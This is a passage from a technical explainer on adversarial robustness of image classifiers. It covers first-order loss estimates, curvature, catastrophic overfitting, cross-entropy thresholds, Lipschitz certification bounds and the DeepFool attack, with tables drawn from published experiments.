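So no perturbation within the budget raises the loss by more than ε‖g‖_q + ω(ε). The next section explains how Finlay and Oberman turn this into a bound on the perturbation needed for misclassification. The maximum covers every possible input, so nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic network. Finlay and Oberman instead sampled the largest errors in batches of images and fitted an extreme-value distribution to them, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods.

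They measured ω for a margin loss, the largest output for a wrong class minus the true class's output, so that the curvature of the cross-entropy doesn't affect the comparison. The table compares their ω values for CIFAR-10 networks with the average first-order estimate, which is the l2 budget times the mean gradient norm they report.

| Training | Average estimate, ε = 0.5 | ω(0.5) | Average estimate, ε = 1 | ω(1) |
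|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.53 | 1.80 | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| PGD examples, 8/255 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

For the ordinary network, the worst error is larger than the average estimate. For both defended networks, the worst error is about a tenth of the average estimate at the smaller budget and about a seventh at the larger one. Comparing a worst case with an average makes the estimate look less accurate than it typically is, but this applies equally to all three networks.

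With constant curvature, doubling the budget should multiply the remainder ω by four. For an undefended ImageNet network, ω does grow about four times, from 0.017 to 0.067. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it grows only 1.7 times, so a single curvature value cannot describe that network's loss over that distance. An l2 length of 0.5 spread over a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes each value about seven times less than the same length spread over a CIFAR-10 picture, and a smooth approximation is more likely to hold when the changes are smaller.

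Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the error separately for each input. Their local linearity measure γ(ε, x) is the largest absolute value of the remainder at x for any perturbation within the budget. Unlike ω, it also counts cases where the loss falls short of the linear forecast. They estimate it by gradient-based search, much as PGD searches for a high loss, and then train the network to minimise

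L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ · ∇L(x)|

where δ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation fails most badly, and λ and μ are weights. Both penalties are necessary. A small γ alone would permit a loss that is perfectly linear and very steep, and a small gradient alone would permit one that starts flat and then climbs.

The search for δ needs far fewer steps than PGD training. Qin and colleagues report 47% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong attack with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the best result at the time. They also matched the best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD-trained Swin transformer in the previous section, which has a newer architecture, later reached 56% on ImageNet at the same 4/255 budget.

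### Curvature and the cost of a given rise

Another way to study the remainder is to approximate it with a quadratic, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, ask how long an l2 perturbation must be to raise the loss by a given amount c under this approximation. If ν is the largest eigenvalue, the length is at least

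(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

A perturbation of length a adds at most ‖g‖a to the loss through the gradient and at most νa²/2 through the curvature. Setting the sum equal to the required rise c and solving for a gives the bound. With a gradient norm of 1 and a required rise of 1, the attacker needs a length of 1 if there is no curvature. A length of 0.5 may be enough at ν = 4, and 0.33 at ν = 12.

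A matching upper bound replaces ‖g‖ with the part of the gradient that lies along the most curved direction. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly in that direction. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.90 after the researchers fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. For two random directions, it would be about 0.02. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore also moves where the gradient changes fastest, so the remainder matters more for attacks than for random noise.

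Exact second derivatives are uninformative for a ReLU network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a small but finite distance apart. Only a few of the 3,072 resulting eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, were large, and fine-tuning on adversarial examples shrank them sharply.

This finding is compatible with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Even if the loss were perfectly linear, thousands of tiny contributions would add up, and upward curvature makes the total larger.

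Srinivas and colleagues tested how much each part matters. They divided the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue by the gradient norm to get a normalised curvature, which does not change when the loss is multiplied by a constant. Under the quadratic approximation, the remainder as a fraction of the estimate is at most this curvature times the length of the perturbation. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and attacked them with PGD at an l2 budget of 0.2.

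| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| PGD examples | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

Cutting the curvature to a quarter while leaving the gradient large gained less than two points. The gradient penalty gained 22 points, although it also lowered the curvature, and adding the low-curvature design to it gained almost five more. In these networks, low curvature therefore helps mainly when the gradient is already small. The theoretical limit is loose, allowing a remainder about five times the estimate even at a normalised curvature of 25.

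### How far off is the estimate in practice?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side. They divided the average loss increase under PGD by the budget, which gives the average gradient norm along the path from the original image to the attacked one. This was about twice the gradient norm at the original images, so the mean loss increase was about twice the first-order estimate.

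The attack changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255, which is roughly a fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that the first-order term dominates, but the loss rose by twice the first-order estimate, so the remainder was as large as the estimate. Their results better support the weaker claim that the gradient norm was a good way to rank networks even though it understated the rise, because the two stayed in a stable relationship throughout training.

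Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a more realistic budget of 4/255. They ran a five-step PGD attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the loss, the gradient and the normalised curvature at points along the path from each original image to its attacked version. They did this for an ordinary Swin transformer and for the gradient-penalty and PGD-trained ones from the previous section.

The ordinary network's average loss soon passed 6.9, the loss of a uniform guess among 1,000 classes. The gradient-penalty and PGD-trained networks were nearly indistinguishable at the original images. Over a larger sample, both had an average l2 gradient norm of 0.31, and their normalised curvatures were 2.15 and 2.17 respectively. The ordinary network's curvature was around 10,000, though a few extreme images dominate that average. A short way along the attack path, the gradient-penalty network's curvature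 rose sharply relative to the PGD-trained network's, and its gradient and loss then rose faster too. The PGD-trained network's loss was the higher of the two very close to the original image, but the lower farther out.

Two networks can have the same first-order estimate and the same curvature at the starting point, yet differ in how much their loss rises. This is partly because an attack can move the image much further than the distance over which the gradient changes substantially. With a normalised curvature of about 2, the gradient changes by its own length over about half a unit in the most curved direction. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 moves it at least 6 units.

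The networks do differ when the error is measured across the whole budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues picked pairs of random points within the budget and compared the loss between them with a straight-line interpolation. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 for the gradient-penalty network and 0.000008 for the PGD-trained one. This probably understates the difference under attack, since random points rarely lie in the directions an attacker would choose.

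### What further steps add

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can account for changes in slope that FGSM misses. The difference between the two attacks' results is therefore a rough test of linearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran both attacks on their CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation size of 4/255, before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
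|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the ordinary network, FGSM leaves 38% of images correctly classified, and an attack with seven smaller steps leaves almost none. After fine-tuning, the extra steps lower accuracy by only about four points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the fine-tuned network easier to fool in one sense, because a simple attack does nearly as well as a complicated one. On Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network, the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks was about ten points at 8/255, twice the perturbation limit used above. This is consistent with the remainder growing faster than the first-order estimate as the perturbation gets larger.

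Most of the gain comes from the first few steps. Going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 0.3 points in both rows. Running most of the attacks in AutoAttack for 200 steps instead of 100 raised their success rate against Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient-penalty network by only 0.02 points. Restarts also add little to the loss, since Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs ended at tightly clustered losses.

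### Can a penalty replace the attack in training?

If the first-order estimate were exact, a trainer could penalise the gradient instead of generating adversarial examples. The accuracy lost by doing so is therefore a practical measure of what the gradient at the original input leaves out. Several groups have trained models on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on either the gradient or the curvature. Each table cell gives accuracy without an attack, then under attack.

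| Source | Penalty on | Budget | With the penalty | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman | Gradient | 2/255 | 91.0%, 81.5% | 93.8%, 83.2% |
| Finlay and Oberman | Gradient | 8/255 | 91.0%, 41.3% | 83.7%, 54.0% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Curvature | 8/255 | 81.2%, 36.3% | 79.4%, 43.7% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, wide ResNet | Curvature | 8/255 | 83.1%, 41.4% | 87.3%, 45.8% |
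| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | Gradient | 8/255 | 77.7%, 39.6% | 69.8%, 42.1% |

The attacks differ between sources, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Adversarial training does better under attack in every comparison. Finlay and Oberman put its lead at about 5%, but their results show 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 points at 8/255. A growing remainder would make the lead widen with the budget, as it does here and in the ImageNet comparison in the previous section. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues extended that comparison to a budget of 32/255 using 100-step PGD, and the gap kept growing but stayed below 10 points.

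Part of the lead may reflect how each group chose to trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. In three of the five rows, the penalised network is more accurate without an attack, by almost eight points in the last. A stronger penalty might have made it more robust while lowering that accuracy somewhat.

Finlay and Oberman's penalty also penalizes both large gradients and upward curvature in the loss. To save computing time, they approximate the gradient norm by taking a short step in the gradient's direction and dividing the change in the loss by the step's length. That change includes the remainder over the step, which upward curvature increases. Training with the penalty took less than half as long as training on PGD examples.

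### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also create a remainder. When a network is trained on FGSM examples to save time, its loss on them can fall in two ways. Its gradients can become small, as the first-order argument assumes, or its loss surface can curve so that the loss is low at the point FGSM reaches but high at other points within the budget. In the second case, robustness to PGD collapses within a short stretch of training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

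Robey and colleagues, for example, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at 8/255, then tested the last checkpoint and the one that did best on held-out images. Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

| Attack | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.96% | 75.43% |
| FGSM | 94.26% | 94.22% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 42.66% | 1.62% |
| APGD | 41.56% | 0.00% |

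APGD fools the last checkpoint on almost every image, yet the checkpoint is more accurate under FGSM than on unperturbed images. The first-order estimate cannot be negative, so it predicts a loss increase on every image. But FGSM corrects the prediction on at least 19% of images, and the loss on those images almost certainly falls. Where it falls, the remainder is negative and larger in magnitude than the estimate. This is probably because FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, which gives the network information about the label that it can learn to use. The best checkpoint already had this flaw, although it still classified more than 40% of images correctly under PGD.

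The collapse also occurs in large modern networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with FGSM, starting each attack from a random point, which is a common precaution. Training collapsed around the 43rd of 100 passes through the data. By the 57th pass, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Anyone who had tested it only with the attack used in training would have thought it robust. (This is a case of gradient masking, which a later section covers.)

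There is good evidence that the changing gradient is the cause, and not simply the use of a single attack direction. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues uses the same direction as FGSM. It measures the squared difference between the gradient at the original input and the gradient a small step away in that direction. Training never uses the loss at the perturbed point. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with this penalty produced the robust accuracies in the table above. Lengthening the PGD attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered the wide ResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%.

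Training with Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty did not collapse either, even though the penalty is equivalent to FGSM training to first order. FGSM training minimizes the loss at the end of the step, which a network can lower through a large negative remainder without reducing the slope at the original image. The gradient penalty depends only on that slope, so a negative remainder does not lower it.

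## How far must the loss rise before the prediction changes?

A rise in loss causes an error only if another class's logit overtakes the true class's. With cross-entropy, the loss at which this happens depends on how the model spreads its probability among the wrong classes. However, the prediction is always right below a certain loss and always wrong above a second, higher one.

### The two thresholds for cross-entropy

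Write K for the number of classes, c for the true class and f_k for the logit of class k. Dividing the softmax through by the true class's exponential leaves only differences between logits:

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(f_k − f_c)), summed over the K − 1 wrong classes k

A loss below ln 2, or 0.693, guarantees a right prediction, and with K classes, a loss of ln K or more guarantees a wrong one. Between these limits, the prediction may be either. If the prediction is wrong, some wrong class has a logit at least as large as the true class's, so its term in the sum is at least 1 and the loss is at least ln 2. If the prediction is right, all K − 1 terms are below 1, so the sum is below K − 1 and the loss is below ln K. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) derive both limits in Example 1 of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, where a tie between the true class and a rival counts as an error.

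The same result follows from the probabilities. If the true class has more than half the probability, no other class can match it. At least one other class must match or exceed it once its probability falls to 1/K or lower, where K is the number of classes.

The last two columns below start from an input whose true class has probability 0.99, and so a loss of 0.01.

| Classes | Always right below | Always wrong from | Smallest rise that can cause an error | Rise that guarantees an error |
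|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.68 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.68 | 6.90 |

With two classes the thresholds coincide, so the loss alone determines whether the prediction is correct. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. If the true class has probability 0.12 and the other nine have about 0.098 each, the prediction is correct with a loss of 2.12. If the true class has probability 0.49 and another class has 0.51, the prediction is wrong with a loss of only 0.713. An attack that moved an input from the first state to the second would cause an error while lowering the loss by 1.41. The minimum rise, ln 2 minus the current loss, is therefore informative only when the current loss is below ln 2.

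The label changes at an exact point that depends on the remaining classes. At a tie, let r be the total probability of all the classes except the two that are tied. The true class then has probability (1 − r)/2, and the loss is

ln 2 − ln(1 − r)

The prediction changes when another class ties with the correct one. The loss at the tie is ln 2 if the two tied classes hold all the probability, and ln K if all K classes are tied. The cat picture from the first section, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, reaches a tie when the logits are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Fox then has a probability of 0.10, so the label changes at a loss of 0.80. This is consistent with the two altered pictures, since the one with a loss of 0.70 is classified correctly and the one with a loss of 0.90 is misclassified. Both losses lie between ln 2 (0.69) and ln 3 (1.10), the limits of the threshold for three classes.

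The lower threshold, ln 2, also sets the constant factor in the first section's upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Every misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is never less than the 0-1 loss.

### Losses with a single threshold

Other losses have no such range. The margin loss, which is minus the margin, is negative for every right prediction and zero or positive for every wrong one, as Le and colleagues note. So is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which one of the attacks in AutoAttack uses:

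DLR = −(f_c − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the cat picture, this loss is −0.5 at first, −0.125 after the smaller change and +0.125 after the larger one. Raising either loss to zero causes an error, however many classes there are, but the required increase varies from input to input.

### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, and so every prediction. It does change the cross-entropy. Here are the same three cat pictures with their logits multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10:

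| Multiplier | Loss on the original | Rise, smaller change (still "cat") | Rise, larger change ("dog") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.296 | 0.496 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.127 | 2.127 |

All three versions make the same predictions on every possible picture. But at the smallest scale, a loss increase of 0.059 accompanies a misclassification, while at the middle scale, the predicted label stays the same after an increase of 0.296. The loss increase therefore doesn't show which of two models is easier to fool unless their logits are on comparable scales.

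As the multiplier shrinks, every loss tends to ln K and every rise to zero. As it grows, the loss on a right prediction tends to zero, and the loss on a wrong one grows roughly in proportion to its negative margin. The DLR loss does not change at all, because the multiplier cancels in the ratio. (Scaling can also spoil an attacker's gradients, which a later section covers.)

### From a loss gap to a distance

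The loss gap, which is the distance between the current loss and the threshold, gives a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs. The bound requires a limit on how fast the loss can rise, which a Lipschitz constant provides. A function is Lipschitz with constant M if moving the input a distance r changes the output by at most M·r. For a differentiable loss, the smallest such M is the largest dual norm of its gradient over all inputs.

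Finlay and Oberman prove the bound in their Proposition 2.2. Let t be a threshold such that every input with a loss below t is classified correctly. The loss at x + δ is at most L(x) + M‖δ‖. If the model misclassifies x + δ, the loss there must be at least t. Putting the two together gives

‖δ‖ ≥ (t − L(x)) / M

For cross-entropy, the loss threshold t must be ln 2, because errors can occur at any loss above that. The gap between the clean loss and t is then at most 0.693, even for an input that the model classifies correctly with near certainty. For the margin loss, t is zero and the gap equals the margin, which grows as the model becomes more confident.

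This bound uses the steepest slope anywhere in input space, which may be far from the image in question. The local version instead uses the limit from the previous section, ε‖g‖_q + ω(ε), where ω(ε) is the worst error of the linear approximation. No perturbation smaller than ε can cause an error if

ε‖g‖_q + ω(ε) ≤ t − L(x)

An image is therefore safe if its loss gap is at least the first-order estimate plus the remainder. For an average image on Finlay and Oberman's gradient-penalty network, the previous section's figures put that sum at 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20 for an l2 budget of 0.5.

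Rescaling the logits does not move the decision boundary, so ideally it would not change the bound either. With the margin loss computed on logits, the bound stays the same because the gap and the Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor. Finlay and Oberman compute the loss on probabilities, where the gap can never exceed 1, so multiplying the logits by a very large number sends the Lipschitz constant towards infinity and the bound towards zero. A very small multiplier makes all the probabilities nearly equal and closes the gap, but the gradients shrink in the same proportion, so the bound approaches the one for the logits, not zero as Finlay and Oberman argue. With cross-entropy and more than two classes, a small multiplier does make the bound useless. In the table above, a multiplier of 0.1 gives the original picture a loss of 1.002, already above ln 2.

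The previous section gave the curvature bounds of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for an arbitrary required rise in loss. With two classes, the required rise is exactly the loss gap, ln 2 − L(x). Substituting it gives bounds on the l2 distance to an error, provided that the loss is nearly quadratic around x. The upper bound shows when an error must exist, whereas the Lipschitz bound can only rule errors out.

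### Which quantities can only be estimated?

One forward pass gives the current loss, one backward pass gives the gradient at the image, and the threshold follows from the definition of the loss. But the Lipschitz constant M, like ω, is a maximum over all possible inputs, so researchers can compute it exactly only for the simplest networks and must estimate it for the rest.

The two obvious ways to approximate the Lipschitz constant err in opposite directions. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a true but very loose upper limit. In *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) got products between 10¹² and 10²³ for their image classifiers, which would guarantee distances too small to be useful. Taking the largest gradient norm over the test images instead gave 13.7 for the outputs of an undefended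 CIFAR-10 network and 1.3 for a heavily regularised one. These values are plausible, but they are lower limits on the true constants, since the gradient may be larger at points between the test images.

For the same two networks, the largest gradient norm of the loss was 85.2 without a defence and 9.2 with regularisation. With cross-entropy's maximum gap of 0.693, the guaranteed l2 distance would be at most 0.008 for the undefended network and 0.075 for the regularised one. Attacks needed median distances of 0.09 and 0.56, respectively. The bound is therefore several times smaller than the distances found by attack, even with an optimistic estimate of the steepest slope.

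Finlay and Oberman compared both versions of their bound with the shortest distances that four attacks found. They estimated M from samples in the same way as ω. The table gives mean l2 distances.

| Network | Lipschitz version | Local version | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.006 | 0 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD examples at 8/255 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, strong gradient penalty | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
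| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.036 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, strong gradient penalty | 0.26 | 1.23 | 1.75 |

The local version is much closer to the attack results in every row except the first. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, ω(0.5) is 1.80, which exceeds the largest possible gap, so the bound guarantees nothing at that budget. Under l-infinity budgets, the Lipschitz version guaranteed nothing for any of the networks.

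The local version is not a guarantee either, because ω is an estimate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it implied that the strongly penalised network would misclassify at most 55.3% of images, but the network misclassified 58.7% under attack. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images and call it a heuristic.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) makes a general objection: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues proposed the same year, estimates the Lipschitz constant near an image from gradients at random points. Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each pixel value to one of 255 steps. This hardly affects predictions on standard images, which already have about that many levels. But it makes the gradient zero almost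 everywhere, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids saturated output units, and enough sample points that some are likely to fall outside a region of masked gradients. These choices make a bad estimate less likely for ordinary networks, but they don't answer the objection, because a finite sample can still miss a steep region.

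The alternative is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual design, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The constant for the whole network is then at most 1, and a single forward pass gives a guaranteed l2 radius equal to the margin divided by √2. The √2 appears because a change in the logits can move two of them in opposite directions. Brau and colleagues stress that without such a design, a large margin guarantees nothing useful, because the constant is unknown. The guarantee covers only the stability of a prediction, which may still be wrong.

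For a long time, these networks were too small to do well on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to between one and two billion parameters, using weight matrices that preserve length exactly. At an l2 radius of 1, this improved the share of ImageNet images that a network provably classifies correctly by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind. That radius is still small, since a perturbation of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes each value by less than one level out of 255.

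### The margin divided by its gradient

Linearising the logits instead of the loss gives a direct estimate of the budget an attacker needs. For a rival class j, the true class leads by f_c − f_j. To first order, a perturbation of size ε can reduce this lead by at most ε times the dual norm of the difference between the two logits' gradients. The prediction therefore flips when, for some rival j,

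ε‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_q > f_c − f_j

Dividing by the norm gives the smallest budget that suffices:

ε* = the smallest value of (f_c − f_j) / ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_q over all rivals j

The class with the smallest ratio is not always the runner-up. In the cat picture, dog trails cat by 1 and fox trails it by 2. If the gradient norms of the differences are 10 for dog and 40 for fox, then changing the prediction to dog takes a budget of 0.10, while changing it to fox takes only 0.05.

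In the earlier worked example, a budget of 8/255 raised the cat picture's loss by about 0.19, according to a linear estimate. We can also estimate the change in the margin linearly if we assume that the dog and fox logits both gain on cat along the same direction. The loss gradient had an l1 norm of 6.14, and the wrong classes' total probability was 0.335, so each logit difference has a gradient norm of 6.14/0.335, or about 18.3. The same budget therefore lowers the margin from 1 to about 0.42. To close the margin completely, the attacker needs a budget of 1/18.3, or about 14/255.

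Rescaling does not change ε*, because it multiplies the margin and its gradient by the same number. The ratio is therefore better than the loss rise for comparing models.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases an attack on the ratio. The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas FGSM and PGD work within a fixed perturbation budget.

1. Compute every class's logit and gradient at the current point.
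2. Find the rival with the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient norm. Its linearised boundary is the nearest.
3. Move exactly to that boundary. Under an l2 norm the step follows the gradient difference, and under an l-infinity norm it follows the signs.
4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.

The attack tends to converge onto the decision boundary without crossing it, so it lengthens the final perturbation by 2%. The first step finds the shortest path to an error for a linear classifier, but for a deep network the attack is greedy and may miss the closest error.

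On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 2.3% and 12%. The comparison favors DeepFool because FGSM is designed for l-infinity budgets and had to use one budget for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. But it also shows that much of a fixed budget can be unnecessary, since extra perturbation may raise the loss much further without adding an error once an image has crossed the boundary.

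### Turning the ratio into a guarantee

DeepFool returns a misclassified input, so the length of its perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to an error. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use nearly the same ratio to get a lower bound. They replace the gradient at x with the steepest gradient anywhere within a radius R of x. No perturbation changes the predicted class if its size is less than

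the smaller of R and (f_c − f_j) / (largest ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_q within R of x), for every rival j

Here c is the predicted class, which for a correctly classified input is also the true one.

In their proof, Hein and Andriushchenko write the change in the logit difference as the inner product of δ and the average gradient along the line from x to x + δ. This change cannot exceed the size of δ times the steepest gradient on the line. To overturn the prediction, the change must be at least as large as the original lead, so the size of δ must be at least the lead divided by the steepest gradient. The guarantee must be capped at R because the gradient could be steeper outside that radius. A larger R raises the cap but may also raise the steepest gradient, so they choose the R that gives the largest guarantee.

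Suppose the input is a single number and the margin at the original input is 1. The margin's slope is 4 there and steepens by 20 per unit of distance. The linear ratio puts the boundary at a distance of 1/4, or 0.25, but the margin actually reaches zero at 0.174. With the best choice of R, the guarantee is 0.145. The linear estimate is too high because the slope steepens along the way, and the guarantee is too low because it assumes the steepest slope throughout. For a linear classifier, all three numbers would be the same.

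The local maximum matters because a good classifier may be nearly flat within each class and steep only between classes. A global Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest transition anywhere, even for an image far from it. In Hein and Andriushchenko's networks with one hidden layer, the global guarantee averaged between 13% and 69% of the local one, depending on the data and the training method. Their method rigorously bounds the local gradient for such networks, but the computation grows rapidly with each added layer. For deep networks of ordinary design, researchers can usually only estimate the steepest local gradient.

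### Why a large gradient does not imply an error

A gradient measures how fast the loss or the margin changes, but not how far the input is from the boundary. The following inputs are for a two-class model with linear logits and an attacker with a budget of 0.03.

| Margin | Norm of margin gradient | Margin ÷ gradient norm | Norm of loss gradient | Loss rise | Prediction after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
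| 2 | 50 | 0.040 | 6.0 | 0.35 | Right |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.020 | 2.4 | 0.07 | Wrong |
| 10 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 2.13 | Wrong |

The input with a margin of 2 has by far the largest loss gradient, and its loss rises almost five times as much as that of the input with a margin of 0.1. Only the input with the smaller margin is misclassified of these two, because the other's logit margin starts twenty times larger and falls only ten times as fast. The input with a margin of 10 is also misclassified, even though its loss gradient is almost zero because the model is nearly certain of its class. Only the ratio of the margin to the norm of the margin's gradient predicts all three outcomes, with the attack succeeding when the ratio is below 0.03.

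With more than two classes, the loss gradient can also be a poor guide to misclassification because it is a probability-weighted average over the wrong classes. A large average may come from many classes that each gain a little on the true class, as in the ten-class example where the prediction was still right at a loss of 2.12. The average can also give little weight to an unlikely class whose logit is rising very fast. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a training penalty on the loss gradient therefore acts mainly on classes that already have appreciable probability, while Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty on logit-difference gradients treats every pair of classes alike.

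## Does a larger average loss rise mean more errors?

Researchers usually average the loss over a whole test set, and an average limits the number of errors only from above. Every misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, as Le and colleagues show, so a model that gets a share e of its inputs wrong has a mean loss of at least e · ln 2. This gives

error rate after attack ≤ mean loss after attack / ln 2

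A model whose mean loss under attack is 0.20 gets at most 0.20/0.693, or 29%, of the attacked inputs wrong. Once the mean reaches 0.693, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the error rate. The bound applies only to the attack that produced the loss. A bound for every possible attack would require the highest loss within the budget for each image, which no practical attack is guaranteed to find.

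A high mean loss does not guarantee any minimum error rate, because a single input's loss has no maximum and a few inputs can account for most of the total. With K classes, a mean of ln K or more implies at least one error, but possibly only one, since every correctly classified input has a loss below ln K. If the largest loss of any input, M, is also known, the error rate must be at least (mean − ln K)/(M − ln K). With ten classes, a mean of 3 and a largest loss of 20, this lower limit is only about 4%.

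### An example with 100 inputs

Suppose three ten-class models each classify the same 100 inputs correctly, with a loss of 0.05 on every one. Each model therefore gives the true class a probability of 95%. An attack then has the following effects:

| Model | Effect of the attack | Mean loss rise | Mean loss after attack | Most errors the bound allows | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 losses rise by 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 93 | 0 |
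| B | Ten losses rise by 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 79 | 10 |
| C | 77 losses rise by 0.649 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 79 | 77 |

Model A has the largest mean rise but makes no errors, because a loss of 0.65 is below ln 2. In model B, the ten affected inputs end at a loss of 5.05, far above ln 10, so the model must misclassify all ten. In model C, the 77 affected inputs end at 0.699, which is just enough for an error if a single rival class takes nearly all the remaining probability. B and C have the same mean loss before and after the attack, yet C makes almost eight times as many errors.

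If all the losses start at 0.05 and none falls, a mean rise of 0.5 can occur with anywhere from 0 to 77 errors. How closely the average tracks the error rate therefore depends on how real attacks distribute the rise among inputs, which only experiments can show.

### Similar networks fall on one curve

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on this question. They trained CIFAR-10 networks that all had six convolutional layers of 64 output channels each and a final linear layer, varying only the training method and its strength. Some networks had a penalty on the l1 or l2 norm of the loss gradient. Others trained on one-step l-infinity or l2 attacks mixed equally with the original images, or on PGD examples with a random start and seven steps, each a fifth of the perturbation budget. The last group used Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty on the differences between logit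 gradients.

They then attacked every network with PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, and plotted each network's vulnerability against its average gradient norm on test images. Vulnerability rose with the gradient norm, and networks from the different training methods fell close to a single curve, so within this set the gradient norm alone predicted a network's vulnerability fairly well.

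Because any one attack may miss some errors, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the measurement with five attacks on ten of the networks trained with the l1 penalty. The attacks were FGSM, its l2 counterpart, an iterative version of each, and DeepFool. The measured vulnerability varied considerably between attacks, but under every attack it rose almost linearly with the gradient norm. Attacks whose steps used the same norm as the budget, l-infinity or l2, caused more errors than the others.

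The choice of gradient norm hardly mattered, because the average l1 and l2 norms were almost exactly proportional across the networks, as expected if the derivatives behave like unrelated random numbers of similar size. In the experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, vulnerability again rose about linearly with the gradient norm. The slope was the same for images of 32, 64 and 128 pixels per side and slightly smaller at 256.

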